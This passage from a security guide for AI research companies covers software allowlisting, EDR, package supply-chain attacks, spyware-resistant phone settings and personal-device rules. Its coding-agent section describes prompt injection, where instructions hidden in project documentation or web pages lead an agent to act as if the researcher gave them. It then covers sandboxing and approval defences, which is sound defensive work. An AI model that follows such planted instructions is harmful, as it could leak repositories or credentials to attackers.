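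Staff will then ask for programs that aren't on the list. Markowsky and White, who both led work on Santa at Google, write in *Santa Past, Present, And Future* that most of the company's endpoints ran Santa in lockdown. They considered it infeasible to maintain allowlists at that scale. Google used "social voting", which let employees approve software by vote. Markowsky and White recommend tools that let users approve low-risk requests themselves and alert the security team to risky ones.

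North Pole Security says Google ran this approach on more than 100,000 Macs for over a decade without disrupting developers. North Pole sells Workshop, a product for managing Santa, so it has a commercial interest in that claim. If accurate, the claim is evidence that many engineers can work under lockdown, but it doesn't tell us how many attacks the lockdown stopped.

Employees may vote in good faith for a popular tool that attackers have compromised, so colleagues' votes are not enough to establish that a program is safe. A company could use voting for most staff and have a security engineer examine every new program for the few dozen people with the most sensitive access.

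Santa also has a standalone mode, which blocks an unknown program until the user approves it with a fingerprint, security key or password. This can stop malware that tries to start unnoticed. It is less useful when the user is deceived. For example, the Safe{Wallet} developer who downloaded a fake investment simulator might have approved it.

For urgent work, North Pole Security offers a temporary switch to monitor mode that ends automatically. Any unknown program can run during that time unless a rule blocks it, so the security team should review any programs that ran for the first time.

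A company that uses Windows can avoid many software approval requests by having App Control trust software installed through the company's management system, an arrangement Microsoft calls a managed installer. But an attacker who takes over the management system can then run programs on every laptop.

### Why research laptops are the hard case

A research engineer's compiler can produce dozens of new programs in a day. These programs are usually unsigned, and no rule covers their hashes, so strict lockdown would stop the engineer from running them.

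Santa's compiler rule approves any new program written by an approved compiler, for six months and only on that machine. North Pole Security says it is usually enough to apply the rule to the final tool in the build process. But Santa would also approve a program compiled from an attacker's source code. The attacker only needs a way to start a build, which a researcher may provide by downloading and compiling a malicious project.

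Python poses a different problem because its scripts are text files that the Python interpreter reads and carries out. Whatever a script does, the operating system detects only an approved program starting, so blocking the script depends on the interpreter. PowerShell, Microsoft's scripting tool, checks with Windows whether a policy covers the whole system and whether it allows the particular file, according to Microsoft's *How App Control works with PowerShell*. Microsoft's *Script enforcement with Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC)* explains that the interpreter then does all the enforcing.

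Microsoft's documentation under the older product name lists PowerShell and several Windows script programs as covered, but not Python. The list may be out of date, because Poulsen's *App Control for Business* (2026) announced a new model for script enforcement. Other products may also have gaps. The Python setting in Arctic Wolf's *Device policy* covers only versions 2.7 and 3.0 to 3.8, while many researchers use newer ones. A company should test its own Python version with a harmless, unapproved script.

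App Control checks compiled code libraries as well as programs, and machine-learning packages often include libraries that no rule covers. It might therefore block a legitimate package while letting a malicious script run. Attackers can also use PowerShell and the build tool MSBuild to get around App Control. Microsoft recommends blocking both unless the business needs them, but engineers are the people most likely to need them.

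Companies have three main ways to deal with this.

| Approach | What it allows | What it costs | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and run code in a remote sandbox | Full lockdown on the laptop | Servers, network delay and no offline work | Code and credentials inside the sandbox |
| Sign local builds with a company key | A single signer rule for all internal programs | A signing service, and a wait at each build | Anything an attacker can get the service to sign |
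| Restrict interpreters | Python only for certain people, folders or commands | Broken tools and constant changes to the rules | Malicious scripts that meet the conditions |

If the signing key is a file on the laptop, malware can use it to sign itself. The company should keep the signing key on a server and require a tap on a security key before signing, though few engineers would tolerate a tap for every small test.

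Restricting interpreters can also slow the laptop. Santa normally caches its decision about a program, but if a rule checks the command's details, Santa has to evaluate it every time the program runs. North Pole Security warns that this can hurt performance when a program runs often, as Python does.

A remote sandbox is probably the best choice for people who can change code near the weights, because their laptops then need to run only a short, stable list of programs. Other researchers could use Santa's compiler rule and accept that Python code remains largely unrestricted.

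File-access rules can reduce the damage when an approved program, such as Python, runs a malicious script. North Pole Security's *Advent Calendar* describes how Santa can let only the Chrome browser read Chrome's cookies, which would stop a Python script from copying session tokens from that file. The same kind of rule can protect the cookies of chat programs such as Slack. Each rule needs exceptions for legitimate uses. Markowsky and White's example also lets a macOS system process read the cookie file. An attacker might still steal the session by taking control of Chrome itself.

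### What EDR records and misses

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is the last step because it works best after the other controls have reduced the number of unusual events to investigate. It typically records which programs start other programs, the commands they use, the files they change and the servers they connect to. Any one of these events may be innocent. It is normal for an editor to start a command line, but an alarm is reasonable if the command line then downloads a script, reads saved passwords and contacts an unfamiliar server.

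Engineers often do things that look like an attack for legitimate reasons, so analysts need to know what is normal for a research team. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) can't detect an attacker using a copied session token on another computer; the company can detect this only on its servers. Malware that controls the operating system's kernel may hide from EDR or stop it. A remote development machine without EDR is another gap, and the ISL1 rule on EDR covers both laptops and servers that store insights.

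EDR software can usually read almost everything on a laptop and disconnect it from the network, and many products let an analyst run commands remotely. An attacker who takes over the EDR console may get access to every laptop at once. Accounts that can use the console should be protected like the organization's most sensitive accounts, and commands that affect many laptops should need a second person's approval. EDR records also need protection, because the commands they record sometimes contain passwords.

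Even a faulty update to such software can disable many machines. Google released Santa in stages, to 1 percent of machines, then 5, 25, 50 and 75 percent, and finally all of them.

EDR can also conflict with allowlisting. Microsoft says some features of its EDR product depend on PowerShell scripts and fail unless an administrator adds rules that let those scripts run without the usual restrictions. A company should run both controls together on a few test laptops before relying on either.

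### Malicious packages and editor extensions

Attacks on software packages bypass much of this protection because developers install the malware themselves using approved tools. Some package managers run a package's code during installation. If the malware finds credentials for publishing packages, it can infect other packages the developer maintains and spread through them.

In 2026, such attacks reached OpenAI through a package and GitHub through the Nx Console editor extension. A hash rule might have blocked any newly compiled program they used, but it would not have stopped a malicious script running inside an approved interpreter or editor.

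AI researchers have faced this kind of attack too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a December 2022 case in which attackers substituted a malicious package for a component of PyTorch-nightly, the newest and least tested version of a popular machine-learning library. The package copied sensitive data from infected systems, but only people who installed PyTorch-nightly between 25 and 30 December were exposed.

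Waiting before installing new versions can stop many of these attacks. Nx Console's malicious version was available for 18 minutes, so a rule to install only versions at least a day old would have blocked it. A seven-day wait would have blocked the PyTorch attack as well. Waiting doesn't help if the malicious code goes unnoticed for longer than the wait, and it delays fixes for flaws.

The company can resolve most of that conflict by updating different software at different speeds. Operating systems and browsers should update quickly, because attackers use known flaws in them against anyone who hasn't updated. Packages and editor extensions can wait a week unless a new version fixes a serious flaw, in which case someone can review it and release it early.

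For ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want companies to pin each dependency to a reviewed version and approve dependencies individually. If a project used 300 packages and each released an update monthly, reviewers would face about 14 new versions every working day. They would need to check most of these automatically and could reserve detailed reviews for packages that run near the weights or install programs on laptops.

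Automatic approval can undo these checks. North Pole Security's Workshop can create rules for programs from several package sources, so developers don't have to request approval. If one of those sources distributes a malicious release, the rules could approve it automatically.

### Coding agents with a researcher's access

An AI coding agent reads files, writes code and runs commands. If it runs under the researcher's account, it can usually open whatever the researcher can, including credentials and internal repositories. Allowlisting offers little protection because the agent uses approved programs such as Python and the shell.

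An attacker may be able to direct the agent without breaking into the laptop, by hiding instructions in project documentation or a web page that the agent reads. The agent may follow them as if they came from the researcher. It can also make a damaging mistake on its own.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose an ISL4 ban on cloud coding assistants, which would keep code and prompts away from outside vendors. The ban wouldn't limit what an agent can do on the laptop, so a permitted, internally hosted agent could still send a repository to an attacker.

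The most reliable protection is to run the agent in a separate environment that contains only the project it needs. The agent's credentials should open only one repository and expire quickly, and its network access should cover only approved addresses. The agent will then need a researcher's help with some tasks, such as downloading a new package.

Many agents can also ask for permission before each command, but people soon stop reading prompts they see hundreds of times a day. Requiring approval for only a few dangerous actions is better. Santa can require a tap on a physical security key before a chosen program starts, and it does not accept a fingerprint instead. An agent can't tap the key itself, though a distracted researcher might tap it on the agent's behalf.

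Workshop customers can also have Santa label each run of a coding agent and every program it starts. A rule could then let a researcher open a tool for managing cloud servers but block the same tool when the agent starts it. North Pole Security's example uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The feature requires Santa version 2026.9 or later. It controls which programs the agent can start, so the company still needs separate rules for the files the agent can read.

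### Testing whether the controls work

A written policy is weak evidence that laptops are protected, because some laptops may still be in observation mode or have forgotten exceptions. The targets in the table are illustrative.

| Check | How to measure it | Illustrative target |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Share of all company laptops that block unapproved programs, including those that have stopped reporting | At least 98 percent, and everyone in the highest tier |
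| Exceptions | Age and owner of every temporary approval | None older than 90 days without a new review |
| Updates | Share of laptops running the required version | At least 95 percent by the deadline |
| Scripts | Result of running a harmless, unapproved Python script | The result that the policy predicts |
| Isolation | Time from a simulated theft of credentials to loss of network access | Under 15 minutes, including at night |

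The share of laptops in enforcement mode can hide the most important failures. If 98 percent of 500 laptops are in enforcement mode, the other 10 may belong to engineers with unusual software and broad access. The company should check whose laptops are not in enforcement mode, as well as tracking the percentage.

The organization should also try to run a harmless unapproved program on randomly chosen laptops to check that it is blocked, since the management system may report a setting as active when it doesn't work. If a tenth of laptops fail to block the program, the chance that a sample of 30 all pass is about 4 percent. If 1 percent fail, that chance is about 74 percent, so a small sample can reveal widespread failures but will probably miss rare ones.

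Allowlisting rules accumulate even when each one made sense at the time. An Australian government control that Microsoft cites requires organisations to validate these rules at least once a year. Quarterly reviews would be better for research laptops, because projects and tools change quickly. According to North Pole Security's *Announcing Santa & Workshop 2026.6*, Workshop can notify the security team the first time anyone approves a piece of software, so the team can question a bad decision before the next review.

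For the isolation test, the security team simulates credential theft on a test laptop without warning the analysts on duty. It should record when the alert appeared, when someone read it and when the laptop lost its connection. At LastPass, an alert took 18 days to reach the right team, and a test like this could have revealed the delay. Isolating a laptop within fifteen minutes is too slow to stop an intruder from copying a code repository in four seconds, but it leaves much less time to explore the servers. The team should also check that the servers reject the laptop's session tokens, because an attacker may already have copied them to another machine.

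## Securing work phones against spyware

Security software can monitor nearly everything on a laptop but not on a phone, because iOS and Android isolate every app, including security apps. A company therefore depends on the protections Apple and Google build in, and mainly has to decide which phones to buy, which settings to use and how much work to allow on them.

CISA's *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024) is the closest thing to an official standard. CISA, the American government's cyber defence agency, wrote it after hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into telephone companies. It is meant for "highly targeted" people in senior government and political positions, but many AI researchers also hold information that foreign intelligence services want. CISA updated it in November 2025, according to BGR's *7 CISA Security Rules Every Android User Should Know*. iDrop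 News' *US Cyber Defense Agency Issues Urgent Warning for iPhone Users* reports that the new version still recommends encrypted messaging, Lockdown Mode and tight limits on what apps can access.

### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional iPhone setting that turns off features attackers have used to install spyware. When Apple announced it, Fortune (2022) listed email attachments, link previews and incoming calls among the features it disables. The call restriction applies to FaceTime calls from strangers, and ordinary phone calls still work. Code in web pages also runs more slowly in Safari, because Lockdown Mode disables a component that speeds it up but has often contained exploitable flaws.

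Lockdown Mode turns off some of the phone's features, such as link previews, so attackers can't exploit flaws in them. It can therefore block attacks through flaws Apple hasn't found yet, which updates can't do. It doesn't protect features that stay on, such as text messaging.

In March 2026 Apple said it knew of no successful spyware attack on an iPhone in Lockdown Mode, as MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026) reports. Citizen Lab has independently confirmed at least two cases in which Lockdown Mode blocked an attack, one with Pegasus and one with Predator, another commercial spyware product. Coruna, an iPhone exploit kit that shares code with Operation Triangulation, quits if it detects Lockdown Mode, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026). Its developers apparently wanted to avoid leaving traces of a failed attack.

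Apple can count only detected attacks, and an attacker able to defeat Lockdown Mode may also be better at hiding afterwards. How much Apple's claim proves also depends on how many targets use the mode. Suppose investigators have confirmed 200 hacked iPhones and 2 percent of likely targets use Lockdown Mode. If the mode gave no protection, there would be only about a 2 percent chance that none of the 200 phones had it on. If just 0.5 percent of targets used it, that chance would rise to 37 percent.

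The Coruna exploit kit checks whether a visitor is using Lockdown Mode, which shows that a web page can detect it. A foreign intelligence service could infer that the visitor has something to protect, but this risk is small compared with the benefit of making most exploit chains harder to use. Coruna also quits when the visitor is browsing privately, but companies shouldn't rely on private browsing because another kit may not check for it.

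Apple suggests Lockdown Mode for people with good reason to believe that spyware may target them individually. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want any phone used for insight-related work to run in a mode like this. Users can exempt a website or app that stops working properly, but each exemption reopens some of the routes of attack that the mode closed. A phone can't enrol in mobile device management (MDM) while it is in Lockdown Mode, so the company has to enrol it first.

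Lockdown Mode doesn't remove spyware that is already on the phone, and spyware that controls the operating system could make the setting look active when it isn't. The company should therefore turn on Lockdown Mode when the phone is new or freshly erased.

### Memory Integrity Enforcement

Many phone exploits depend on a program reading or writing memory it shouldn't. Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement combines hardware and software to stop this. Apple introduced it on the iPhone Air and all iPhone 17 models, and it is always on.

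When a program asks for a piece of memory, the phone labels that piece with a secret tag and gives the program the same tag. The processor compares the two each time the program uses the memory. If they differ, the processor blocks the access, and the operating system can shut the program down.

Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes how memory tagging stops two common errors. A buffer overflow, which FORCEDENTRY exploited, spills data into the next piece of memory. Neighbouring pieces have different tags, so the processor blocks the write at the boundary. In a use-after-free error, a program uses a piece of memory that it has given up and the system has assigned to something else. The phone changes the tag when it reassigns the memory, so the program's old tag no longer works.

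An attacker could try to guess a tag, since a four-bit tag has only 16 possible values, but a wrong guess normally crashes the program and leaves a record. It would be better for the attacker to learn the tag first. This is possible because processors work ahead on instructions they expect to need, which can reveal secrets through small differences in timing. Apple says it designed its chips so that tags don't affect this early work. It also limited another leak of this type, so that an attacker would typically need 25 or more suitable pieces of code to make an exploit at least 95 percent reliable.

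Memory tagging misses an overflow that stays within one piece of memory, because the tag there doesn't change, though Apple calls such flaws extremely rare. It also doesn't stop attacks that exploit a mistake in a program's logic without corrupting memory. The protection covers the kernel and more than 70 other system processes, but developers of other apps have to turn it on. A company could ask the makers of its messaging and email apps whether they have.

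Apple's own attack team tested the design from 2020 to 2025. The team tried to rebuild exploit chains that attackers had used against iPhones, replacing flaws that no longer worked with new ones, but could not get any of the chains to work. This is better evidence than a list of features, but Apple chose the chains and judged the results. Trainers at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American non-profit that teaches journalists digital security, called the feature the best thing Apple had done for iPhone security in years. They are well informed and don't sell phones, but they did not test the feature.

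### Android's Advanced Protection Mode

Advanced Protection Mode, which Google introduced with Android 16 in 2025, turns on a group of protections with one switch and stops the user from disabling them individually. It blocks apps from outside approved stores, keeps Google's malware scanner running and makes Chrome require encrypted connections. On phones with suitable hardware, it also turns on memory tagging. Google's similarly named Advanced Protection Program protects a Google account from phishing and hijacking, and CISA recommends it to Gmail users. A researcher with an Android phone should use both.

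Blocking outside apps stops a common trick in which attackers disguise spyware as a legitimate app. The user installs it, so the attacker needs no exploit chain. SecurityWeek describes Android spyware that attackers disguised as the messaging apps WhatsApp, Signal and ToTok.

Android's memory tagging has known weaknesses. Apple cites two research projects, StickyTags and TikTag, which showed that timing differences on Google's Pixel phones could reveal tags and let an attacker bypass the protection in Chrome and the kernel. Apple has an interest in criticising a competitor, but other researchers found these attacks. An attacker still needs a memory flaw to exploit, so tagging makes an attack harder even on a Pixel.

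Android phones vary much more in security than iPhones, so the choice of model matters more. CISA recommends manufacturers that release security updates at least monthly, promise them for at least five years, and make phones that store encryption keys in dedicated hardware.

### Updates and the time from patch to attack

Attackers can use a security update to find the flaw it fixes. They can compare the old software with the new, find the code that changed and write an exploit for phones that don't have the update yet.

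Attackers can keep using a flaw long after it is fixed, as the Coruna exploit kit shows. The kit contained 23 exploits for iOS versions released between September 2019 and December 2023. One used a browser engine flaw that attackers had already exploited before Apple fixed it on 22 January 2024. A surveillance company's customer was still using that exploit in February 2025, and a suspected Russian espionage group used it on Ukrainian websites that summer. By the end of 2025, criminals operating from China had put the whole kit on many fake websites, mostly about finance. iPhones running iOS 17.3 or later were already safe from that browser exploit.

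When it introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement, Apple wrote that no widespread malware attack on iPhones had ever succeeded. The criminals' use of Coruna puts that claim in doubt, though Google does not say how many phones they infected.

Updates work less well against newer tools. DarkSword, the kit behind the iOS 18.5 attacks in the Poisoned Source campaign, has had several users since November 2025, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. WASOC's *Apple Active Exploit Chain DarkSword* (2026), an alert from a government security centre in Western Australia, lists six flaws the kit used, three of which attackers exploited before Apple had released a fix. An employee who installed every update the day it came out would still have been exposed to those three for a time. Google recommends Lockdown Mode where an update isn't possible, but flaws like these are a reason for high-risk staff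 to use it on updated phones too.

AI could shorten the time between a patch and the first attack by speeding up the work of comparing two versions of a program to find what changed. Neither kit shows whether this has happened. Google noticed comments in Coruna's final malware that a language model may have written, but that part steals data after the break-in. Most of the dates for Coruna show how long attackers kept using an exploit they already had, and are little help in estimating how fast someone could write a new one. A company therefore shouldn't treat those long gaps as a safe period for postponing updates.

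CISA recommends automatic updates and a weekly check that they have worked. Relying on the weekly check alone would delay an update by three and a half days on average, and sometimes by a full week. The two-day limit for critical updates at RAND's level 3 is a better target for research staff. Phone updates rarely break anyone's work, so there is little downside to installing them this quickly.

Old phones get some fixes late or not at all. On 11 March 2026, eight days after Google published its analysis of Coruna, Apple released an update for iOS 15 and 16 to protect devices that can't run the latest version, 9to5Mac reports. Phones on iOS 13 or 14 had to move to iOS 15 first. A company should replace a phone before its maker ends full support. CISA recommends the newest hardware because software updates can't add features that need a new chip.

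### Restarts, apps and accounts

Some spyware exists only in the phone's memory, so a restart removes it. Coruna's malware, for example, loads itself into a system process that manages power, and that process ends when the phone restarts. The attackers may be able to infect the phone again, but each attempt takes effort and gives the company another chance to notice. A restart doesn't recover data they have already copied, so it doesn't protect against malware like that in Poisoned Source, which copied data and then left the phone.

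Restarting also helps if someone takes the phone. After a restart, the keys that decrypt most of its data are not in memory until the owner enters the passcode. Recent iPhones, and Android phones in Advanced Protection Mode, restart automatically after about three days without being unlocked. A phone in daily use never goes that long without being unlocked, so a weekly manual restart is still worthwhile.

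Every app that accepts messages, calls or files from strangers is another program an attacker can try to exploit. Installing one messaging app on a work phone instead of six reduces this exposure and leaves the company fewer apps to update. Removing an app's access to the microphone or location limits what an attacker who controls only that app can collect.

Accounts also need protection, because an attacker may be able to get in through the telephone company. Text messages aren't encrypted, so anyone with access to the carrier's network can read a login code sent by text. An attacker may also persuade the carrier to move the researcher's number to another phone (SIM swapping). CISA recommends passkeys or physical security keys for important accounts, and a PIN on the carrier account. Adding a security key is not enough if the account still accepts text codes, because the attacker can use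 those instead.

CISA advises against personal VPNs, which move the risk from the internet provider to the VPN company. That advice doesn't apply to a VPN an employer requires for access to its systems.

### What MDM can enforce and why it misses spyware

At ISL2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want every phone that accesses insight systems enrolled in a central mobile device management (MDM) system. The company can use it to require encryption, a screen lock and a minimum software version, restrict which apps employees install, and erase lost phones remotely.

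MDM sends commands and queries to the phone's operating system. It can check which version the phone runs, which apps are installed and whether a passcode is set. It can't search the phone's memory or see what other programs are doing, because the operating system blocks ordinary apps and management tools from doing so.

Spyware delivered through a full exploit chain doesn't appear in the phone's list of installed apps. Coruna's malware, for example, hides inside a process that normally runs on every iPhone. An attacker who controls the kernel could also falsify what the phone reports. A phone marked compliant in the MDM console has reported the right settings but may still have spyware.

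The company can look for signs of spyware outside the phone, such as the Wi-Fi traffic that led Kaspersky to Operation Triangulation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend a filtering DNS service at ISL2. DNS translates a website's name into its address, and the filter refuses to do this for sites known to belong to attackers. The filter does little against new attacker sites. It also conflicts with CISA's advice to turn on iCloud Private Relay, which sends Safari's lookups through other servers. On a managed work phone, the company's filter is probably the better choice, because its logs can help with an investigation.

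MDM administrators belong in the company's highest security tier, because their accounts can erase every phone.

### What encrypted messaging protects

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipients' devices can read a message. The hackers who broke into the telephone companies stole call records and some private communications. Encryption would have hidden the contents of messages from them, but not necessarily who contacted whom and when.

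Some messaging apps stop encrypting without making this obvious. An iPhone may send a message as an ordinary text if iMessage is unavailable, so CISA tells users to turn off this fallback. According to iDrop News, messages sent between iPhones and Android phones over RCS, the successor to text messaging, also had no end-to-end encryption in November 2025. Using one app such as Signal for all work conversations avoids both problems.

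Encryption stops helping once an attacker controls the phone, because spyware can read messages on the screen or record a call through the microphone. Disappearing messages limit how far back the attacker can read, but the attacker keeps anything already copied.

An attacker can also take over a messaging account without touching the phone. *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (FBI and CISA, 2026) describes Russian operatives who posed as the app's support staff and asked for verification codes, PINs and backup recovery keys. With the recovery key, they could read old messages as well as new ones. The key remains valid even if the victim opens a new account with the same phone number, so the victim has to generate a new key. The new key doesn't protect a backup the attackers have already downloaded. The targets were mainly officials, military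 personnel and journalists, but the method would work just as well on a researcher.

Another method abuses Signal's option to read messages on a second device. Users add a device by scanning a QR code, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation explains that attackers trick people into scanning a code that adds the attacker's device instead. Signal then delivers every new message to the attacker, even though its encryption is working normally.

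Large group chats are riskier because one compromised member exposes the whole conversation. For illustration, if each of 20 members had an independent 2 percent chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of at least one being compromised would be about 33 percent. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues forbid staff from sharing insights through any mobile messaging service, including encrypted ones.

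### One phone, two phones or no work data

| Arrangement | What spyware could get | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One hardened phone for everything | Work and private messages, email, login approvals, sound and location | Private apps and contacts give attackers more ways in |
| A work phone and a private phone | Work data from one phone, private data from the other, sound and location from either | People get tired of carrying both and start to mix their uses |
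| No work data on any phone | Private data, sound and location | Staff reply more slowly and need a laptop to read anything |

Separate work and private phones help most if the work phone has few apps and only colleagues know its number. An attacker who gets the researcher's private number from a conference organiser can reach only the private phone. Spyware on that phone could still record through its microphone, so both phones should be kept out of sensitive meetings.

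Email is the hardest thing to remove. It contains years of attachments and technical discussion, and anyone can use it to send the phone a file. At ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let companies choose between banning work email on phones and requiring an approved email app with company restrictions in place of the phone's built-in one, particularly on iPhones. They also want staff to log out of accounts that contain insights when they aren't using them. The approved app can keep attachments from being opened or saved elsewhere, but it won't stop spyware that controls the whole phone.

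A ban on opening work material on phones suits the few dozen people with the most sensitive access. Those on call for urgent problems can get a phone alert without details, then open their laptops to read about the problem. Most other researchers could each use one company phone with hardened settings and restricted email, because a stricter rule may push them to discuss work on phones the company doesn't manage.

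### Setup checklist

The company should work through these steps in order, starting with a new or freshly erased phone.

| Step | Reason | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a recent model with memory tagging | The processor blocks many common memory errors | Compare the exact model with the maker's list |
| Enrol the phone in MDM | The company can enforce settings and erase a lost phone | Confirm that the phone has reported today, and erase a test phone |
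| Turn on automatic updates, with a two-day limit for critical ones | Kits like Coruna depend on out-of-date phones | Compare the installed version with the maker's latest release |
| Turn on Lockdown Mode or Advanced Protection Mode | Attackers lose features they use to get in | Look at the setting on the phone and review any exemptions |
| Install only approved apps and remove unneeded permissions | Each app is a possible way in | Compare the installed apps with the approved list every quarter |
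| Use passkeys or security keys and turn off text codes | Attackers can intercept or phish the codes | Try to log in with a text code, which should fail |
| Set a PIN on the carrier account | It makes SIM swapping harder | Ask the carrier for a change and see whether it demands the PIN |
| Turn off the fallback to ordinary text messages | Carriers and intruders in their networks can read them | Check the messaging settings on the phone |
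| Remove unknown linked devices from messaging apps | An attacker's device receives every new message | Review the list of linked devices monthly |
| Block work email or limit it to the approved app | A stolen mailbox can reveal years of work | Try to add the work account to the phone's own email app |
| Restart the phone weekly | A restart removes spyware that exists only in memory | Set a reminder and ask about it at each device review |

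## Setting rules for personal devices and home networks

A company that secures all its own devices can still lose information through devices it doesn't own. In February 2026 Google warned that foreign governments were approaching employees of defence companies directly. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Threats to the defense industrial base*, the methods include fake recruitment sites and attacks on contractors' personal email, and they often escape company monitoring.

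### How attackers get round the company

The Chinese group APT5 sent tailored phishing emails to current and former employees of major aerospace and defence contractors, according to The Hacker News (2026). The News International's *Google warns of state-sponsored cyberattacks targeting defense sector employees* reports that the emails drew on details such as an employee's children, location or local elections. Former employees are useful targets because they remember a good deal about their work and their old employer no longer manages their devices.

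Attackers also target people who are looking for jobs. UNC6446, a group linked to Iran, hid malware in software for writing CVs and taking personality tests. A researcher who is thinking of leaving will probably job hunt on a personal computer and may not want to report a problem to the security team. Another group spread Android malware through a copy of a Ukrainian military AI company's website.

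Attackers can also reach company systems through a personal device. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes North Korean attackers who used deception to exploit a link between personal and corporate systems, then moved into a company's cloud and stole millions of dollars in cryptocurrency.

Some attackers target private accounts directly. In August 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Distinct Clusters Target Individuals of Interest to Russia* described phishing that abuses two ordinary login features and doesn't require the account's main password. The first is the app-specific password, a code that lets an older email program into an account without a second login check. An attacker who persuades someone to create one and hand it over can read their mail. The second is OAuth, which lets a user give one service access to their account on another. An attacker can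 trick the user into granting that access. Google links one of the groups behind the phishing to APT29 with moderate confidence, according to Security Affairs' *Fake Conferences, OAuth and WhatsApp*. Accounts in Google's Advanced Protection Program can't create app-specific passwords, so researchers should enrol their private accounts too.

Luke McNamara, an analyst at Google, argues in Help Net Security's *The defense industrial base is a prime target for cyber disruption* (2026) that an engineer's LinkedIn profile or a developer's private GitHub account is as much a part of the attack surface as the company firewall. A LinkedIn profile mostly helps an attacker choose and deceive a target, while a private GitHub account may contain work code or a valid access key.

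These cases show that states target employees outside work, but not how often. Most come from the defence industry, so they are indirect evidence about AI companies. There is even less evidence about home networks. The News International mentions them as targets, but the cases above concern devices, accounts and recruitment.

### Four rules for personal phones

A company that keeps personal devices out of its research still has to decide whether staff may read email, calendars and chat on their own phones. It has four main options.

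Under all four, an attacker who compromises a personal phone can listen to meetings through its microphone, track its owner's location, and read their contacts and private chats about work. The last column of the table lists only what the attacker gets beyond this.

| Rule | What the employer can see | What the employer can erase | Extra work data that spyware can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban on work use | Nothing on the phone | Nothing | None, if staff obey |
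| Managed work area on the employee's phone | Work apps, phone model, software version, basic security settings | The work area | Everything the employee opens in the work area |
| Access through a browser only | Logins, pages opened on company systems, the phone's network address | Nothing on the phone, though it can end the session | Pages on the screen, typed passwords, the session token |
| Company-paid second phone | Apps and settings on the company phone, sometimes its location | The whole company phone | None, unless staff copy work to the private phone |

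A managed work area, which Android calls a work profile, keeps work apps and their data separate from private ones. iPhones have a similar arrangement for employee-owned devices. The employer can stop people from copying text out of work apps and can delete the work area when someone leaves, but it can't read private messages or see private photos. These limits depend on how the company enrols the phone, because full enrolment may let an administrator erase everything, including family photos. The company should tell staff in writing which type of enrolment it uses and test the erase command on a spare phone first.

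The separation protects work data from a nosy private app, but not from spyware that controls the operating system, which can read both areas.

Browser access leaves less data on the phone, but an attacker can still steal the session. Some companies use remote desktops instead, so that files stay on a server. However, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that UNC1549, a group linked to Iran, escaped from remote sessions run with Citrix software and reached the underlying machine or nearby parts of the network. The group did this after logging in, so credentials stolen from a private computer could be enough to start such an attack. Sessions open to personal devices should therefore run on isolated machines that can reach only a few unimportant systems.

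A company can only partly enforce a full ban on using personal devices for work. It can set its servers to refuse devices it doesn't manage, but it can't prevent two colleagues from discussing an experiment in a private chat. They are more likely to do so if the company gives them no other way to talk away from their desks.

A second phone solves that problem at a modest cost. Suppose a phone costs $600 and lasts three years, and its contract costs $30 a month. That is $560 per person a year, or $280,000 for 500 people, which is probably less than the company pays one senior researcher. Everyone who works on sensitive projects should get a company phone and follow a full ban on personal phones. A managed work area is enough for other staff if it gives no access to research code or research chat.

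### Device-free rooms

None of these rules protects a conversation held next to a compromised phone. If each of ten people in a meeting had a 1 percent chance of carrying one, the chance that at least one was in the room would be almost 10 percent. The obvious remedy is to leave phones outside.

The lockers should be down the corridor or have soundproofing, because a phone beside an open door can still pick up the meeting. A pouch that blocks radio signals is a poor substitute, since the phone can record inside it and send the recording later. The rule also has to cover smart watches, wireless earbuds and private laptops. Any television or conference system in the room needs the same scrutiny, because it may have a microphone and a network connection.

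Some people need a hearing aid or an insulin pump that connects by Bluetooth. The company should approve these devices once, in private, so that their owners don't have to explain a medical condition at the door.

If each person remembers to leave their phone outside 95 percent of the time, there is a 46 percent chance that someone will bring one into a meeting of 12. A sign on the door is therefore not enough, but each way of checking for phones also has a weakness.

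| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The host asks everyone before starting | Forgetfulness | Anyone who lies |
| The host compares used lockers with the number of people | Phones that never reached a locker | Second phones, and it raises false alarms about phones left at desks |
| A radio detector in the room | Devices that are transmitting | A phone in flight mode that is recording |
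| A metal detector at the door | Silent devices as well | Very small devices, and it slows everyone down |

For most research meetings, it is probably enough for the host to ask whether anyone has a phone and for someone to count the phones in the lockers occasionally. The company can reserve detectors for the few rooms where people discuss complete training methods. Someone who finds a phone in their pocket halfway through a meeting should be able to say so and take it out of the room without punishment, since otherwise they will keep quiet about it.

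Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the highest levels of protection to involve separate facilities, shielded against the stray signals that electronic equipment gives off. This shielding addresses a different leak than lockers do, and it costs far more.

### What to fix at home

The most valuable measure is to keep work logins off family computers. The second stage of the LastPass breach went through an engineer's home computer. A computer that several people use for games and downloads gives attackers more ways in than a managed laptop does. People tend to break this rule in an emergency, such as when their work laptop fails at the weekend, so a company can keep spare laptops ready for staff on call.

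The next rule is to keep work and personal cloud accounts and password stores separate. If a researcher signs in to the browser on her work laptop with a personal account, the browser may copy her saved work passwords to every other computer that uses that account. The company can block personal browser profiles on its own laptops. Shared family accounts pose a similar problem, because messages and photos from a researcher's phone may also appear on a family tablet.

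Stolen credentials can remain useful for years. Google Cloud describes an attacker who got into a company's systems in late 2025 with access keys that had probably leaked in a 2022 incident at a password-management company. If someone finds a work access key in a private password store, the company should replace it, as it would a key found on a laptop.

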